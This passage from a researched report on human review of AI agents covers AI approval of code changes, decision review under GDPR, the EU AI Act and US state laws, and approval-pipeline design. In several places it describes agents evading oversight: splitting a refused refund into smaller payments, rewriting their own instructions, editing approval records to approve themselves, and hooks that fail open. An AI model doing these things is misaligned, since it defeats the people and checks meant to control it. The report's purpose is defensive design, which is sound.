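The last of these would affect the shop, whose ruleset requires one approval for everything outside the protected files, including the rounding function in `src/common/numbers.py`. Under a permissive policy, Claude's approval could meet that requirement, and Copilot's faulty edit could merge without any colleague seeing it.

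Mawer mainly criticises a starter policy that Anthropic offers, which lets almost any change merge once it passes Claude's review, with the author as the only person involved. Claude Approvals always requires a person to approve changes to a few files, including the policy itself and CODEOWNERS, but not `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` or the workflow files. The shop's own ruleset would still protect its instruction and workflow files, but at a company without one, an agent could rewrite its own instructions. The shop should also add the `.claude/` directory to its own list of protected files, because once an organisation has set up the product, anyone who can merge a policy file into a repository can turn Approvals on there.

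As with Meta's risk score, the author's wording can influence a classifier's answer. Mawer therefore proposes that classifiers may add reviewers but never remove them. Wrongly adding a security engineer takes a little extra time, but wrongly removing one may let a fault go live. The Claude Code team's second classifier follows this rule, while its first classifier and Meta's RADAR break it. A team can still save time under this rule by listing the paths that need no human reviewer, such as help pages, and letting a classifier call for one when an edit there looks unusual.

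Anthropic advises most customers to start in observe-only mode, in which the product reports what it would decide but doesn't approve anything. ryanvale (2026) warns in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用* that even this mode can alter a team's existing process. If the policy covers every file in a change, automatic Code Reviews usually stop unless a matching rule requires them. The observe-only check also ends with a neutral result, which GitHub treats as a pass. A team could therefore have fewer reviews during the trial than before it, without noticing. Anthropic's example policy avoids this with a line that keeps the reviews running.

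### The case for AI approval

Supporters can point out that the alternative is often no review at all. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites Faros AI's measurements of 22,000 developers. As their teams used more AI, the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%, and the median review took more than five times as long. This happened because people couldn't keep up, not because anyone had decided to stop reviewing.

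An AI can read every change without having the power to approve it, though, so this argument supports AI review. It supports AI approval only when waiting for a person does more harm than that person's review would prevent. That is plausible for a spelling correction, but for a change to payments, it is more sensible to find more reviewers or merge fewer changes.

People may also be worse at reviewing than they think. In a test reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), 1,053 paid participants stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while a classifier stopped 89%. Judging one command is a different task from reading a code change, and an owner who knows the payments code may do far better than a stranger who approves commands all day. Still, an organisation that insists on human approval should have some evidence that its own reviewers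 catch problems.

Finally, supporters can cite results from three companies. Merges at Anthropic rose while the share of reverts fell, and Meta and Vercel had little trouble with the low-risk changes they merged without human review. But Anthropic and Vercel sell AI tools, Meta was measuring its own system, and all three kept people reviewing sensitive changes. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that Anthropic describes Claude's review as "one layer of a broader process". The results support AI approval of changes that someone has already sorted as low-risk, but they aren't evidence of what happens when a company turns on a permissive policy for its whole repository.

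### The case against it

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that AI reviewers sometimes reject correct code, and that more detailed instructions can make them worse by encouraging them to look for errors. One could reply that a false alarm only delays a good change, which is much less harmful than approving a bad one.

That reply fails when another agent acts on the alarm. The AI company Imbue (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus correctly fixed how a web browser reads colours. An AI reviewer then asked for more tests. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet, added them but also rewrote the rounding, which broke the fix. Giving the correcting agent softer instructions made such damage less common. A simpler protection is to cancel outdated approvals, as the shop's ruleset does.

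Critics also worry that people will stop understanding their own software. The Claude Code team accepts that no member has a complete picture of the product. When someone needs to understand a part, Claude writes an explanation in a few minutes. This works for questions people know to ask, but a colleague who happens to read a change may notice a problem nobody would have thought to ask about.

The hardest objection to letting an AI approve changes is that someone has to be accountable for a bad approval. On the Claude Code team, whoever merges a change owns it and normally fixes what goes wrong. This works when a person merges, but if a scheduled agent writes a change, Claude approves it and GitHub merges it automatically, the rule makes nobody responsible. The organisation would have to name someone in advance, most sensibly the person who owns the policy that allowed the change.

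At the shop, the head of the platform team could be accountable for a policy that lets an AI approve changes to the help pages, preferably a different model from the one that wrote the changes. The policy shouldn't cover `src/payments/`, or `src/common/` while it still contains the rounding function.

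## Reviewing decisions about people, money and running systems

A live decision has no diff, so the reviewer needs other information. Whether the agent is making a decision about a person, moving money or operating on a running system determines what the reviewer needs to see and which cases are worth holding.

### Decisions about a person

A system that refuses loans, rejects job applicants or closes accounts usually produces a score or recommendation with a few reasons. A reviewer who sees only this output has little basis for disagreeing with it. The reviewer also needs to see the documents the applicant or customer sent, the rule the system applied, and anything the system inferred, such as an income guessed from a postcode.

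Draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) proposed in August give the example of a property company that declines to renew a lease because its system predicts that the tenant won't pay. The system had counted several breaches of the rental agreement, but an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the system again would give the same answer because it has no record of the investigation, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's own evidence. If the tenant's record is spotless and the system's data matches it, the reviewer should suspect a fault in the system and examine that instead.

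An organisation can formally reverse most of these decisions, but often too late to help. A bank can approve a loan two weeks after refusing it, but by then the seller may have found another buyer. An employer can reconsider an applicant it rejected, but it may have already filled the job. If a bank closes a customer's account the day before rent is due, the customer misses the payment even if the bank later reopens the account.

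The best trigger for review is a decision that goes against the person. If a system wrongly approves a loan, the bank loses money and has a strong reason to look for the cause. But the bank may never find out about a wrongful refusal, because the applicant bears the loss.

An agent can decide against someone without refusing them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* counts a decision as an adverse outcome if it denies, ends or materially reduces access to something like credit or housing, or if it sets terms so much worse than other people's that they effectively shut someone out. Delay can do the same harm. An agent that isn't allowed to refuse a claim, but is allowed to ask for more documents, can leave a weak claim open indefinitely, so any case still undecided after a set number of days should go to a person.

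Hiring is the hardest case for this trigger because most applicants are unsuccessful. In another of the draft's examples, an employer's system picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview, so it makes 77 decisions against people. An employer that can't read 77 files could read the ones nearest the cut-off and a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because the system may rank a good candidate with an unusual career near the bottom.

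### Movements of money

Someone approving a payment needs to know who will receive it, whether the bank details are new, which order or invoice it settles, and how much the agent has already paid the same recipient. Without that total, a reviewer can approve a series of payments that each look reasonable but add up to too much.

A shop can cancel a purchase before dispatch and often return the goods afterwards, but a bank transfer is much harder to recover once the recipient has moved the money.

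Payments usually need review when they exceed a set amount. This limits the loss from any one payment, and the payment service can enforce it without relying on the agent. But if the shop requires approval above £200 and the agent's attempt to refund a customer £900 fails, the agent may try smaller sums until one works and then pay £180 five times. The limit should therefore apply to the total paid to each customer over a day or a week. Similarly, a subscription at £15 a month should count as £180 a year.

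An amount limit also misses small, repeated errors, so the shop still needs its random sample. If 300 refunds a month are each £40 too high, the shop loses £12,000 a month, possibly without any refund reaching the limit.

An action can also need review because it involves something the organisation hasn't dealt with before. Fraudsters send invoices that match a real supplier's in everything but the account number. A person should therefore check the first payment to new bank details before it goes out, even when it is small, preferably by ringing the supplier on a number the company already had.

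### Operations on running systems

For a running system, the reviewer needs the exact command, the system it will act on, a list of what it will destroy and the date of the last backup that someone has tried restoring. At PocketOS, a reviewer who saw only the words "delete volume" would not have known that the backups would be deleted too.

Adding servers is easy to reverse and costs only their rent, but removing them at a busy hour can cut customers off. Rolling software back to an older version can fail if the newer version has started storing records in a format the older one can't read. Deleted data can be restored only while a copy still exists.

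Waiting for approval can also do harm, because an outage continues in the meantime. If a faulty release costs $1,000 a minute and an engineer takes 15 minutes to wake up and log in, the wait alone costs $15,000. It makes more sense to approve some operations in advance. For example, an agent might return to the last working version immediately, add servers up to a spending limit, or remove up to a tenth of them in an hour, with a person checking the next morning. The agent should still wait for approval before destroying data, since a late deletion rarely hurts anyone, and before any operation it has never carried out on that system.

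### Why stated confidence is a weak trigger

Another option is to let the agent act when its model states high confidence and send the other cases to people. But a language model generates its stated confidence as text, and this may not match how often the model is right, as with the ratings from Meta's AI reviewer. If the stated confidence is 95% in almost every case, a rule that sends people everything below 90% will send them almost nothing.

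A model's stated confidence is calibrated when it matches the model's accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. To check this, an organisation can have people decide a few hundred cases without seeing the model's answers, group the cases by the model's stated confidence and count how often the model was right in each group. Suppose an insurer checks 400 claims on which the model stated about 95% confidence, and the model was right on 340. That is 85%, so the insurer should treat a stated 95% as 85% from then on. If the insurer accepts at most one error in 20, it can't rely on the model alone for those claims.

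A model's average accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on one type of claim. If it got 288 of the 320 typed claims right (90%), it got only 52 of the 80 handwritten claims right (65%).

A model can also become poorly calibrated without warning. After a flood, the insurer may receive claims unlike any it tested the model on, and the model may make many more mistakes while the confidence it reports stays the same. Even a well-calibrated model can accept a forged receipt if the people who checked its answers were fooled by similar ones.

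Ordinary software can check the amount, and usually the direction and novelty too, so these three checks should sort most cases. Calibrated confidence is still useful under Mawer's proposed rule for classifiers, which lets it add cases to the human queue but never remove them.

### What the law requires

The laws below concern decisions about people. None of them tells a shop when to check an ordinary refund or a server operation.

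Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use by clarifying that it can apply even when a human could have made the decision.

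A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even when a person is the last step in the process. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied scores to banks and argued that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, but much the same reasoning seems to apply to an agent whose recommendations staff nearly always follow. European data protection authorities already treat decisions with only token human involvement as solely automated.

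Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer), override their outputs and stop them. It requires people to approve individual outputs only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database. No one may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

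These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes employment and credit assessment among the uses with the 2027 date, and remote biometric identification is on the same list. For insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, but not claims handling.

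California's rules on automated decisions are part of a package that formally took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027. They apply only where a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement has three conditions, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that can't show all three must offer people either a way to opt out of the automated process or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result, with some exceptions. The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare,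 but not insurance.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. The new law does not require anyone to review a decision before it takes effect. A person who receives an adverse outcome can ask for human review afterwards, and the organisation must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the power to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The August draft of the detailed rules also called for, wherever feasible, a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had, and it barred automated tools from assisting.

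Colorado adopted final rules on 19 November that require an organisation declining to provide a review to show with specific evidence that a review would not be commercially reasonable (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). However, a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after a judge rules on a motion from xAI, an AI company that is challenging the law (Moore & Van Allen, *Colorado ADMT Act Update*, 2026). xAI has until about 17 December, 28 days after the rules were adopted, to file the motion.

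Much of the insurance business falls outside the Colorado law. Insurers covered by the state's existing rules on algorithms and outside data count as complying with it, and a separate clause exempts most health insurers.

Health insurers face stricter rules in California, where Senate Bill 1120 has since January 2025 barred them from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified clinician may make that decision, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The tool may still approve care, so in effect the law requires a clinician only for decisions that go against the patient. Colorado's own law on AI in health coverage decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

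### Review beforehand and appeal afterwards

People often call both of these "human review", but they protect different people.

| Rule | Before the decision takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A person must take a real part, unless an exception applies | Human intervention on request, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to step in, and two must confirm a biometric match | No appeal under this article |
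| California's privacy rules | Human involvement is optional, but takes the system outside the rules | A human appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out or another exception applies |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Nothing | Human review on request, where commercially reasonable |
| California's Senate Bill 1120 | A clinician must make any refusal based on medical necessity | Not part of this rule |

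Reviewing decisions before they take effect covers everyone affected, including people who would never complain. Appeals help only those who learn about the decision, understand the reason for it and have time to argue. If a system wrongly refuses 100 people and 10 of them appeal and win, the organisation may believe it has corrected its mistakes even though the other 90 are still wrongly refused.

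But an appeal can bring in evidence that no earlier reviewer had. The tenant knew about the investigation, but the property company's system had no record of it, so a careful employee with the same file might also have declined the lease. For decisions that can leave someone without a home or an income, an organisation needs both a review beforehand and a way to appeal afterwards.

An organisation can also reduce the difference by pausing the decision during the appeal. Colorado's October draft would have required a pause, where possible, while someone corrected the data behind an adverse outcome, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). A landlord can easily leave a tenant in place for another fortnight, but an employer can't hold a vacancy open for every unsuccessful applicant.

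### Example: 1,000 insurance claims a day

Suppose an insurer in the EU uses an agent to handle 1,000 home and travel claims a day. The agent may pay small claims in full without asking anyone, but it can only propose refusing or reducing a claim, and a person decides. The figures are invented, but an insurer could replace them with its own.

| Size of claim | Agent would pay in full | Agent would refuse or reduce | Total |
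|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €200 | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| €200 to €1,000 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Over €1,000 | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| All claims | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The insurer is choosing between a limit of €200 and one of €1,000. Reviewers take 10 minutes to check a payment and 30 minutes to check a proposed refusal or reduction. They cost €40 an hour, and each spends six hours a day on reviews. A claim that goes to a person takes two days longer.

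| | €200 limit | €1,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the agent pays alone | 460 | 760 |
| Payments sent to people | 410 | 110 |
| Refusals and reductions sent to people | 130 | 130 |
| Total sent to people | 540 | 240 |
| Reviewers needed | 23 | 14 |
| Cost of review per day | €5,333 | €3,333 |

The higher limit saves €2,000 a day in reviewers' wages and spares 300 people a two-day wait for money the agent was ready to pay, but nobody checks the 300 payments between €200 and €1,000. If 2% of those payments are wrong, by an average of €500, the errors cost €3,000 a day. Reviewers would have to catch two-thirds of the errors to cover their wages, so by the cost rule the higher limit is better unless the insurer's reviewers can do that. If 4% of the payments were wrong, catching a third of the errors would be enough.

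An insurer that picks the higher limit should still check a random 2% of the claims the agent pays on its own. That is about 15 claims a day, or two and a half hours' work. The checks would show whether the 2% error rate was right, and might also reveal that customers have learned the limit and started claiming just under it, at €990.

The choice of limit doesn't directly affect the 130 people whose claims the agent proposes to refuse or reduce. If 26 of those proposals are wrong and the reviewers catch half, then under either limit 13 people a day lose money the insurer owes them, and their only remedy is to appeal.

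The limit can affect them indirectly, though. If the insurer chooses €200 but hires only 14 reviewers, they will have about 63% of the time they need and would have to spend 19 minutes on each refusal instead of 30 to keep up, so checking more payments could easily leave more people wrongly refused.

In Europe, refusing a valid claim probably counts as a significant decision under Article 22, so reviewers must play a real part in it. By contrast, in one example from Colorado's August draft, a claims administrator lets a system refuse a home insurance claim with no human involved, and the insurer's duty is to send the claimant a proper notice explaining the refusal.

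### When the reviewer almost always agrees

Critics of mandatory review argue that reviewers change very few decisions. If the insurer's reviewers accept 98% of the 130 refusals and reductions the agent proposes each day, they change two or three. Reviewing all 130 costs €2,600, or about €1,000 for each one changed.

The insurer can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether that money is wasted. Reviewers who agree with 98% of the agent's proposals may be doing their job perfectly if the agent is wrong 2% of the time, but if it is wrong 20% of the time, they are missing at least nine in ten of its mistakes. The insurer can find out by having reviewers decide a sample of claims before they see the agent's proposals.

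Reviewers can also help in ways that the count of changed decisions doesn't measure. A reviewer who reads refusals all week may notice that 20 of them misread the same clause about water damage, and get the agent's instructions corrected before it proposes more refusals like them. But this depends on reviewers reading the policy and having someone to report the error to.

Businesses have a legal incentive to appoint reviewers who do neither. The National Law Review points out that a business with enough human involvement avoids California's rules on automated decisions altogether. Reviewers must analyse the output and other relevant information, a requirement meant to exclude a person who just clicks "approve", but a regulator will find it hard to tell from outside whether a reviewer has done this analysis.

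Under Colorado's October draft, if a decision-maker saw a system's output and the decision matched it, the law would presume that the system had materially influenced the decision unless the organisation could show otherwise. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would also apply when a trained reviewer reached the same answer independently, so he argues that it penalises accuracy and discourages companies from paying for review.

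He is right that agreement in a single case proves nothing. But the presumption gives the person affected an explanation and a chance to ask for another review, without finding anyone at fault. That is a small burden for a company whose reviewers think for themselves. The company can also rebut the presumption with evidence of independent judgement, which is easy to collect if reviewers record their own view before opening the system's.

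According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), witnesses at Colorado's October hearing also disagreed about whether a review should count as meaningful based on its independence and quality or on whether it changes the outcome. Independence is the better test, because a reviewer whose work counts only when it reverses a decision has a reason to reverse decisions that were right.

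If the insurer's reviewers decide several hundred of these claims without seeing the agent's proposals, and still reach the same decision as the agent on 98% of them, the insurer has a good case for lighter checks wherever the law allows. If they reach the same decision on only 80%, they have been deferring to the agent when they could see its proposals.

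## Building the human review request into the pipeline

When a person has to review an output first, the pipeline must stop the agent, send someone a request and save the agent's state until they answer. It must then do exactly what that person approved, perhaps many hours after the agent asked. Current tools handle the pause well but leave much of the rest to the organisation.

### The states of a request

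Suppose the shop's customer service agent tries to refund £260 for a torn coat. The shop requires approval for refunds above £200, so the refund becomes a request for review. A reviewer can approve, edit or refuse the request, which expires if nobody answers.

| State | What the system stores | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The order, amount, recipient and agent's reason | The agent describes one action and submits another |
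| Checked by machine | The result of each automatic check | A check crashes and the request passes anyway |
| Waiting | The agent's progress, the reviewer's name and the deadline | Nobody sees the request |
| Approved | Who approved it, when, and exactly what they saw | The amount changes afterwards |
| Edited | Both versions and the editor's name | The system mixes old values with new ones |
| Refused | The reviewer's reason | The agent tries again in smaller amounts |
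| Expired | When the deadline passed and whom the system had notified | A late approval still goes through |
| Carried out | The payment service's receipt | The system pays twice |
| Recorded | The proposal, decision and outcome under one number | The agent can alter the record |

The record should let the shop tell whether a wrong refund came from the agent, a reviewer's edit or the payment system. AG-UI's *Interrupts*, part of an open protocol that connects agents to the apps people use, links the agent's proposal, the person's decision and the result, which would make this possible.

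### Pausing without a running program

A program that waits for a reviewer's answer uses memory and may lose its progress if the server restarts. It is safer to save the agent's progress, shut the program down and start it again when the answer arrives.

AWS Step Functions, a service that runs multi-step workflows, can pause a workflow for human review. AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions* describes a task token, a random string that the workflow sends out with the request. The workflow pauses for up to a year, until a program returns the token and reports success or failure. In AWS's *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions*, the workflow emails the request and continues once the recipient approves. The agent should never see the token, because returning it resumes the workflow.

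In December 2025, AWS (2025) announced a similar pause for Lambda, its service for running short programs. According to AWS's *Callback*, there is no computing charge while a Lambda function waits.

The OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can turn a paused run into text that a company can store in its own database. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* points out two risks. The text includes any background data the application gave the run, so a password in that data ends up in the database. Developers may also change the agent while a request is waiting, in which case new code resumes old work. OpenAI recommends saving the agent's version number with each paused run and keeping that version available to finish it.

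Claude Code can pause for review using a hook, a script that runs before the agent acts. According to Anthropic, a hook can defer a tool call, which ends Claude's turn so that another program can collect the reviewer's decision and resume the session later. The session stays on disk for 30 days by default. But deferral works only when Claude makes a single tool call in that turn. If it makes several at once, Claude Code ignores the deferral and applies its normal permission rules, so a team can't rely on deferral alone to hold a dangerous command.

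### Approving one exact version

An approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. The system can enforce this with a hash, a short code computed from the content that changes if anyone alters it. For a coat purchase, for example, the system would compute a hash from the order, amount, currency and recipient, and store it with the approval. It would then compute the hash again just before paying. If the amount had changed by even a penny, the hashes wouldn't match and the approval would no longer count.

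Anthropic applies the same idea to software releases in a worked example about an insurer's customer website. A hook lets Claude release to the development environment and prompts the person running the session for approval before a release to staging. It blocks a release to production unless a change ticket (a formal request to alter a live system) shows approval for that exact version. The version appears to be identified by its git commit ID, which is a hash. The example accepts IDs shortened to seven characters, but the full 40 would be safer because a program can use trial and error to create another commit with the same first seven characters.

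A hash protects only the content the system includes in it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, ties an approval to the exact command, the folder it runs in and, where possible, the program that runs it. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also includes the script file when it can, and denies the run if that file changes after approval. The project describes this as best-effort, and a script that loads a second file could still behave differently than the reviewer expected.

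Some convenience features undo this protection. The OpenAI SDK lets a reviewer approve a tool for the rest of a run, and the approval still applies if the run pauses and resumes. A reviewer who used this option for the £260 refund would also approve a later one for £2,600. The option may be acceptable for a tool that reads help pages, but the shop shouldn't offer it for payments. When an agent operates a computer's screen, one approval can also cover several actions, such as moving the pointer and then clicking, so the reviewer needs to see all of them.

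If the reviewer edits the request, for example by reducing the refund to £220, the edited version needs a new hash. AG-UI recommends replacing the whole original set of values with the edited set, which prevents the system from combining the new amount with an old recipient. If a separate system handles approvals, LangChain, which makes the agent-building library LangGraph, advises making the changed request a new job there. Editing the request also makes the reviewer one of its authors, so a colleague should approve any increase or change of recipient, though the shop might let reviewers make small reductions themselves.

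### Checking again and acting once

The facts behind a request can change even if the request doesn't. For example, a colleague might refund the customer by phone while the coat refund waits. LangChain advises rereading outside information, such as prices, stock and policies, after a long pause. Before paying, the shop's system should check that nobody has already refunded the order, that the customer's total is within the daily limit and that the approval hasn't expired. If a check fails, the system should send the request back to the reviewer with the new facts, because the reviewer based the approval on the old ones.

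The system also has to handle repeated messages. If the connection drops after the approval page sends "approved" but before a reply arrives, the page may send the message again. AG-UI requires that repeating the same answer be safe. The system can ensure this by giving each request a number that the payment service also stores, so that a second payment with the same number has no effect. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

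When an approval arrives, LangGraph restarts the current step from its beginning, not from the line where it paused. If that step emails the customer or pays a refund before asking for approval, the customer gets a second email or refund when the run resumes. LangChain recommends putting such actions after the pause, preferably in a separate step.

A crash just after the payment is harder to handle, because the money has gone but the system hasn't recorded it. When the system restarts, it should check whether the payment service has already processed that request number. If the check is inconclusive, a person should find out whether the payment went through before anyone retries it.

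### When nobody answers or a check fails

If no one answers a review request, it should expire and the action should stay blocked. Serverless Land's sample *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow* automatically rejects a request that goes unanswered for 24 hours. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends the same approach for agents that do security work, and says the action should also stay blocked if the review system is unavailable. In an objection period, by contrast, the action goes ahead if no one objects.

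The deadline should be shorter than the tool's maximum wait. A year is too long to wait for a refund decision, and a customer with a torn coat may deserve an answer the same day. With a four-hour deadline, the shop could alert a backup reviewer after two hours. The backup needs the same authority as the first reviewer and must not be the person who gave the agent the task. The first answer from either reviewer should close the request. The system should report an error for any late answer, as AG-UI requires, so that the late reviewer doesn't think the refund went out.

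AWS also offers a heartbeat limit, which helps distinguish a slow reviewer from a broken approval system. The approval system has to send a signal at set intervals while the request waits. If the interval is 10 minutes and the system crashes, the workflow fails within about 10 minutes instead of waiting until the full deadline.

Automatic checks can also fail without blocking anything. By default, if a Claude Code hook crashes or runs out of time before a tool call, the call continues through the normal permission rules. Exit code 1, which programs usually return when they fail, doesn't block the call on its own either. A mistyped file name can therefore leave a team with a safety check that never runs. To address this, Anthropic provides a setting, `onFailure`, that blocks the call whenever the hook fails. Claude Code does deny a call by default when a hook asks for confirmation and nobody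 is there to answer.

### Keeping the agent away from the approval

The program that carries out an action should be separate from the agent that requests it. DevToCash's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Gates for DevOps AI Agents* (2026), a post on a small engineering blog, shows how this might work for server repairs. The agent has no server passwords and can only propose one of three reversible actions, such as restarting a program. A person reviews the proposal in Slack. A separate program holds the passwords and acts only when it receives a signed, single-use approval token that expires after five minutes.

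A weakness of this design is that the proposing side signs the token and puts it inside the "approve" button before anyone has approved the action. The signature therefore proves that nobody altered the action, but not that a person agreed to it. It would be safer for the approval service to sign only after checking who clicked.

The agent must also be unable to write to the approval records, as Anthropic notes about its release example. An agent that could edit change tickets could approve its own. The hook isn't enough by itself, because it identifies each environment by a label that anyone adding a server can choose, so a production server could be labelled as development. An engineer could also alter the hook's result by changing the settings of the session that runs it. Anthropic therefore advises having the production server check the ticket too.

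Refusals need care because an agent may try to get the same result another way. Anthropic's hook gives Claude the reason for a refusal and instructions for getting approval, which Claude can pass on to the person it is working for. The shop should also show earlier refusals to the next reviewer, in case the agent splits a refused refund into smaller ones.

### Approvals before GitHub runs or deploys code

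Even after colleagues have approved and merged a change, a company may want someone to decide when it goes live. GitHub supports this through environments, which are named destinations such as staging and production. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* explains that an administrator can list up to six people or teams as reviewers for each environment. The deployment waits until one of them approves it, and the job can't read the environment's secrets before then. The shop could therefore keep its payment keys in the production environment.

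Only one approval is needed, so listing both the payments and platform teams doesn't require both to agree. The shop has to use its branch rules to require both approvals before the merge. It should also turn on the setting that stops people from approving deployments they started. But if a colleague starts the deployment by merging an agent's change, the developer who asked the agent for that change could apparently still approve its release.

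Private repositories can require reviewers only on GitHub's Enterprise plan. If a reviewer rejects a deployment, the workflow fails. According to the documentation for GitHub's server edition, a deployment also fails if nobody approves it within 30 days. GitHub can also delay a deployment for between one minute and 30 days, or have an outside service, such as a monitoring product, check whether it is safe to proceed. The outside checks are still in preview.

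By default, someone must also give a much earlier approval, before workflows run on Copilot's changes. Copilot can't find out whether its code passes the tests until then, so GitHub added an option in March 2026 to remove this step. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets, so removing the step seems reasonable only where workflows hold no secrets and can only read the code.

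### What the request should contain

A reviewer should be able to decide from the request without searching other systems for basic facts. This is how the shop might ask to release its fix for voucher refunds.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Replace version 3b70e5d with version 9ac41f2 on the live payments service |
| Reason | Customers who paid partly by voucher are getting the full price back |
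| What it affects | All refunds, about 150 a day, of which 12 involve vouchers |
| Test evidence | All tests pass, and a trial return of a £50 coat bought with a £10 voucher paid £40 |
| How to undo it | Restore the old version in four minutes, though refunds already paid will stay paid |
| Deadline | 4 p.m. today, after which the request expires |
| If refused | The old version stays, and the shop keeps overpaying by about £120 a day |

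The last row gives the cost of waiting. The fault costs £120 a day, so the reviewer has time to ask a question and release tomorrow, but would need to act faster if it cost £120 a minute.

Software should fill in as much of the request as possible. The agent can write the reason, but the versions, test results and number of affected refunds should come directly from the systems that hold them. DevToCash recommends showing the actual state before and after the action instead of the agent's description. OpenAI advises giving the reviewer only the context needed to judge the action, which keeps important facts from getting lost in a long transcript.

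A template helps only if somebody checks that the agent has filled it in. Microsoft offers one for agents' pull requests, with headings for the goal, files, steps, success criteria, risks and rollback plan. The accompanying sample check only looks for the template file in the repository, so an agent could leave every heading blank and still pass. As written, the check also has the wrong folder path, so it would block every change until someone corrected it.

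### How long requests wait

Even a well-written request can spend most of its life in a queue. For a single reviewer, a standard model gives the average time from submission to decision:

time in system = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. The model assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, that some take much longer to review than others, and that the reviewer takes them in order. For a reviewer who can handle 10 an hour:

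| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time in system | One request in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 6 hours |

The review itself takes an average of six minutes in every row, and the rest is waiting. Going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals an hour adds 19% to the work but quadruples the average time. At 10 or more, the queue has no stable length. At 12, it grows by about 16 requests over an eight-hour day.

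At eight arrivals an hour, about one request in seven takes more than an hour, so a one-hour deadline would make many reasonable requests expire. If agents automatically resubmit expired requests, the queue grows even longer. An agent should have to show that the action is still necessary before it resubmits a request.

**Batching.** Agents often finish several pieces of work together. If they submit requests five at a time but still average eight an hour, the average time rises from 30 minutes to 90. Spreading the requests out avoids this. Reviewers, however, can save time by handling similar requests together. If seeing all the torn coats in one sitting lets a reviewer handle 12 requests an hour instead of 10, the average time at 9.5 requests an hour falls from two hours to 24 minutes, not counting time spent waiting for a group to form. Each refund should still have its own approval, so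 that one doubtful claim doesn't delay the others or get approved with them.

GitHub recommends sending review comments to Copilot in a batch. The shop's branch rules cancel earlier approvals when Copilot responds to a comment by pushing new code, so five separate comments could send the same change back to its reviewers five times.

**Priorities.** Suppose one of the 9.5 requests each hour is urgent, and the reviewer finishes the current review and then takes any urgent request first. Urgent requests then take about 12 minutes on average, while the others take about 2 hours 13 minutes. The longer time for the others is acceptable if the urgent label is accurate. Agents shouldn't choose the label, because an agent trying to finish its task has a reason to call everything urgent. The shop can set it by rule, for instance by marking a request urgent if there is an outage or a customer is waiting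 on the phone.

**Backup reviewers.** A little help makes a large difference to a busy reviewer. If 9.5 requests arrive each hour and a backup takes 1.5 of them, about nine minutes' work, the main reviewer's average turnaround falls from two hours to 30 minutes. A second full-time reviewer sharing the same queue would bring it below eight minutes. Backups matter even more when the main reviewer is away. If nobody covers a one-hour lunch break, the backlog takes about 19 working hours to clear, because the reviewer has time for only one extra request every two hours.

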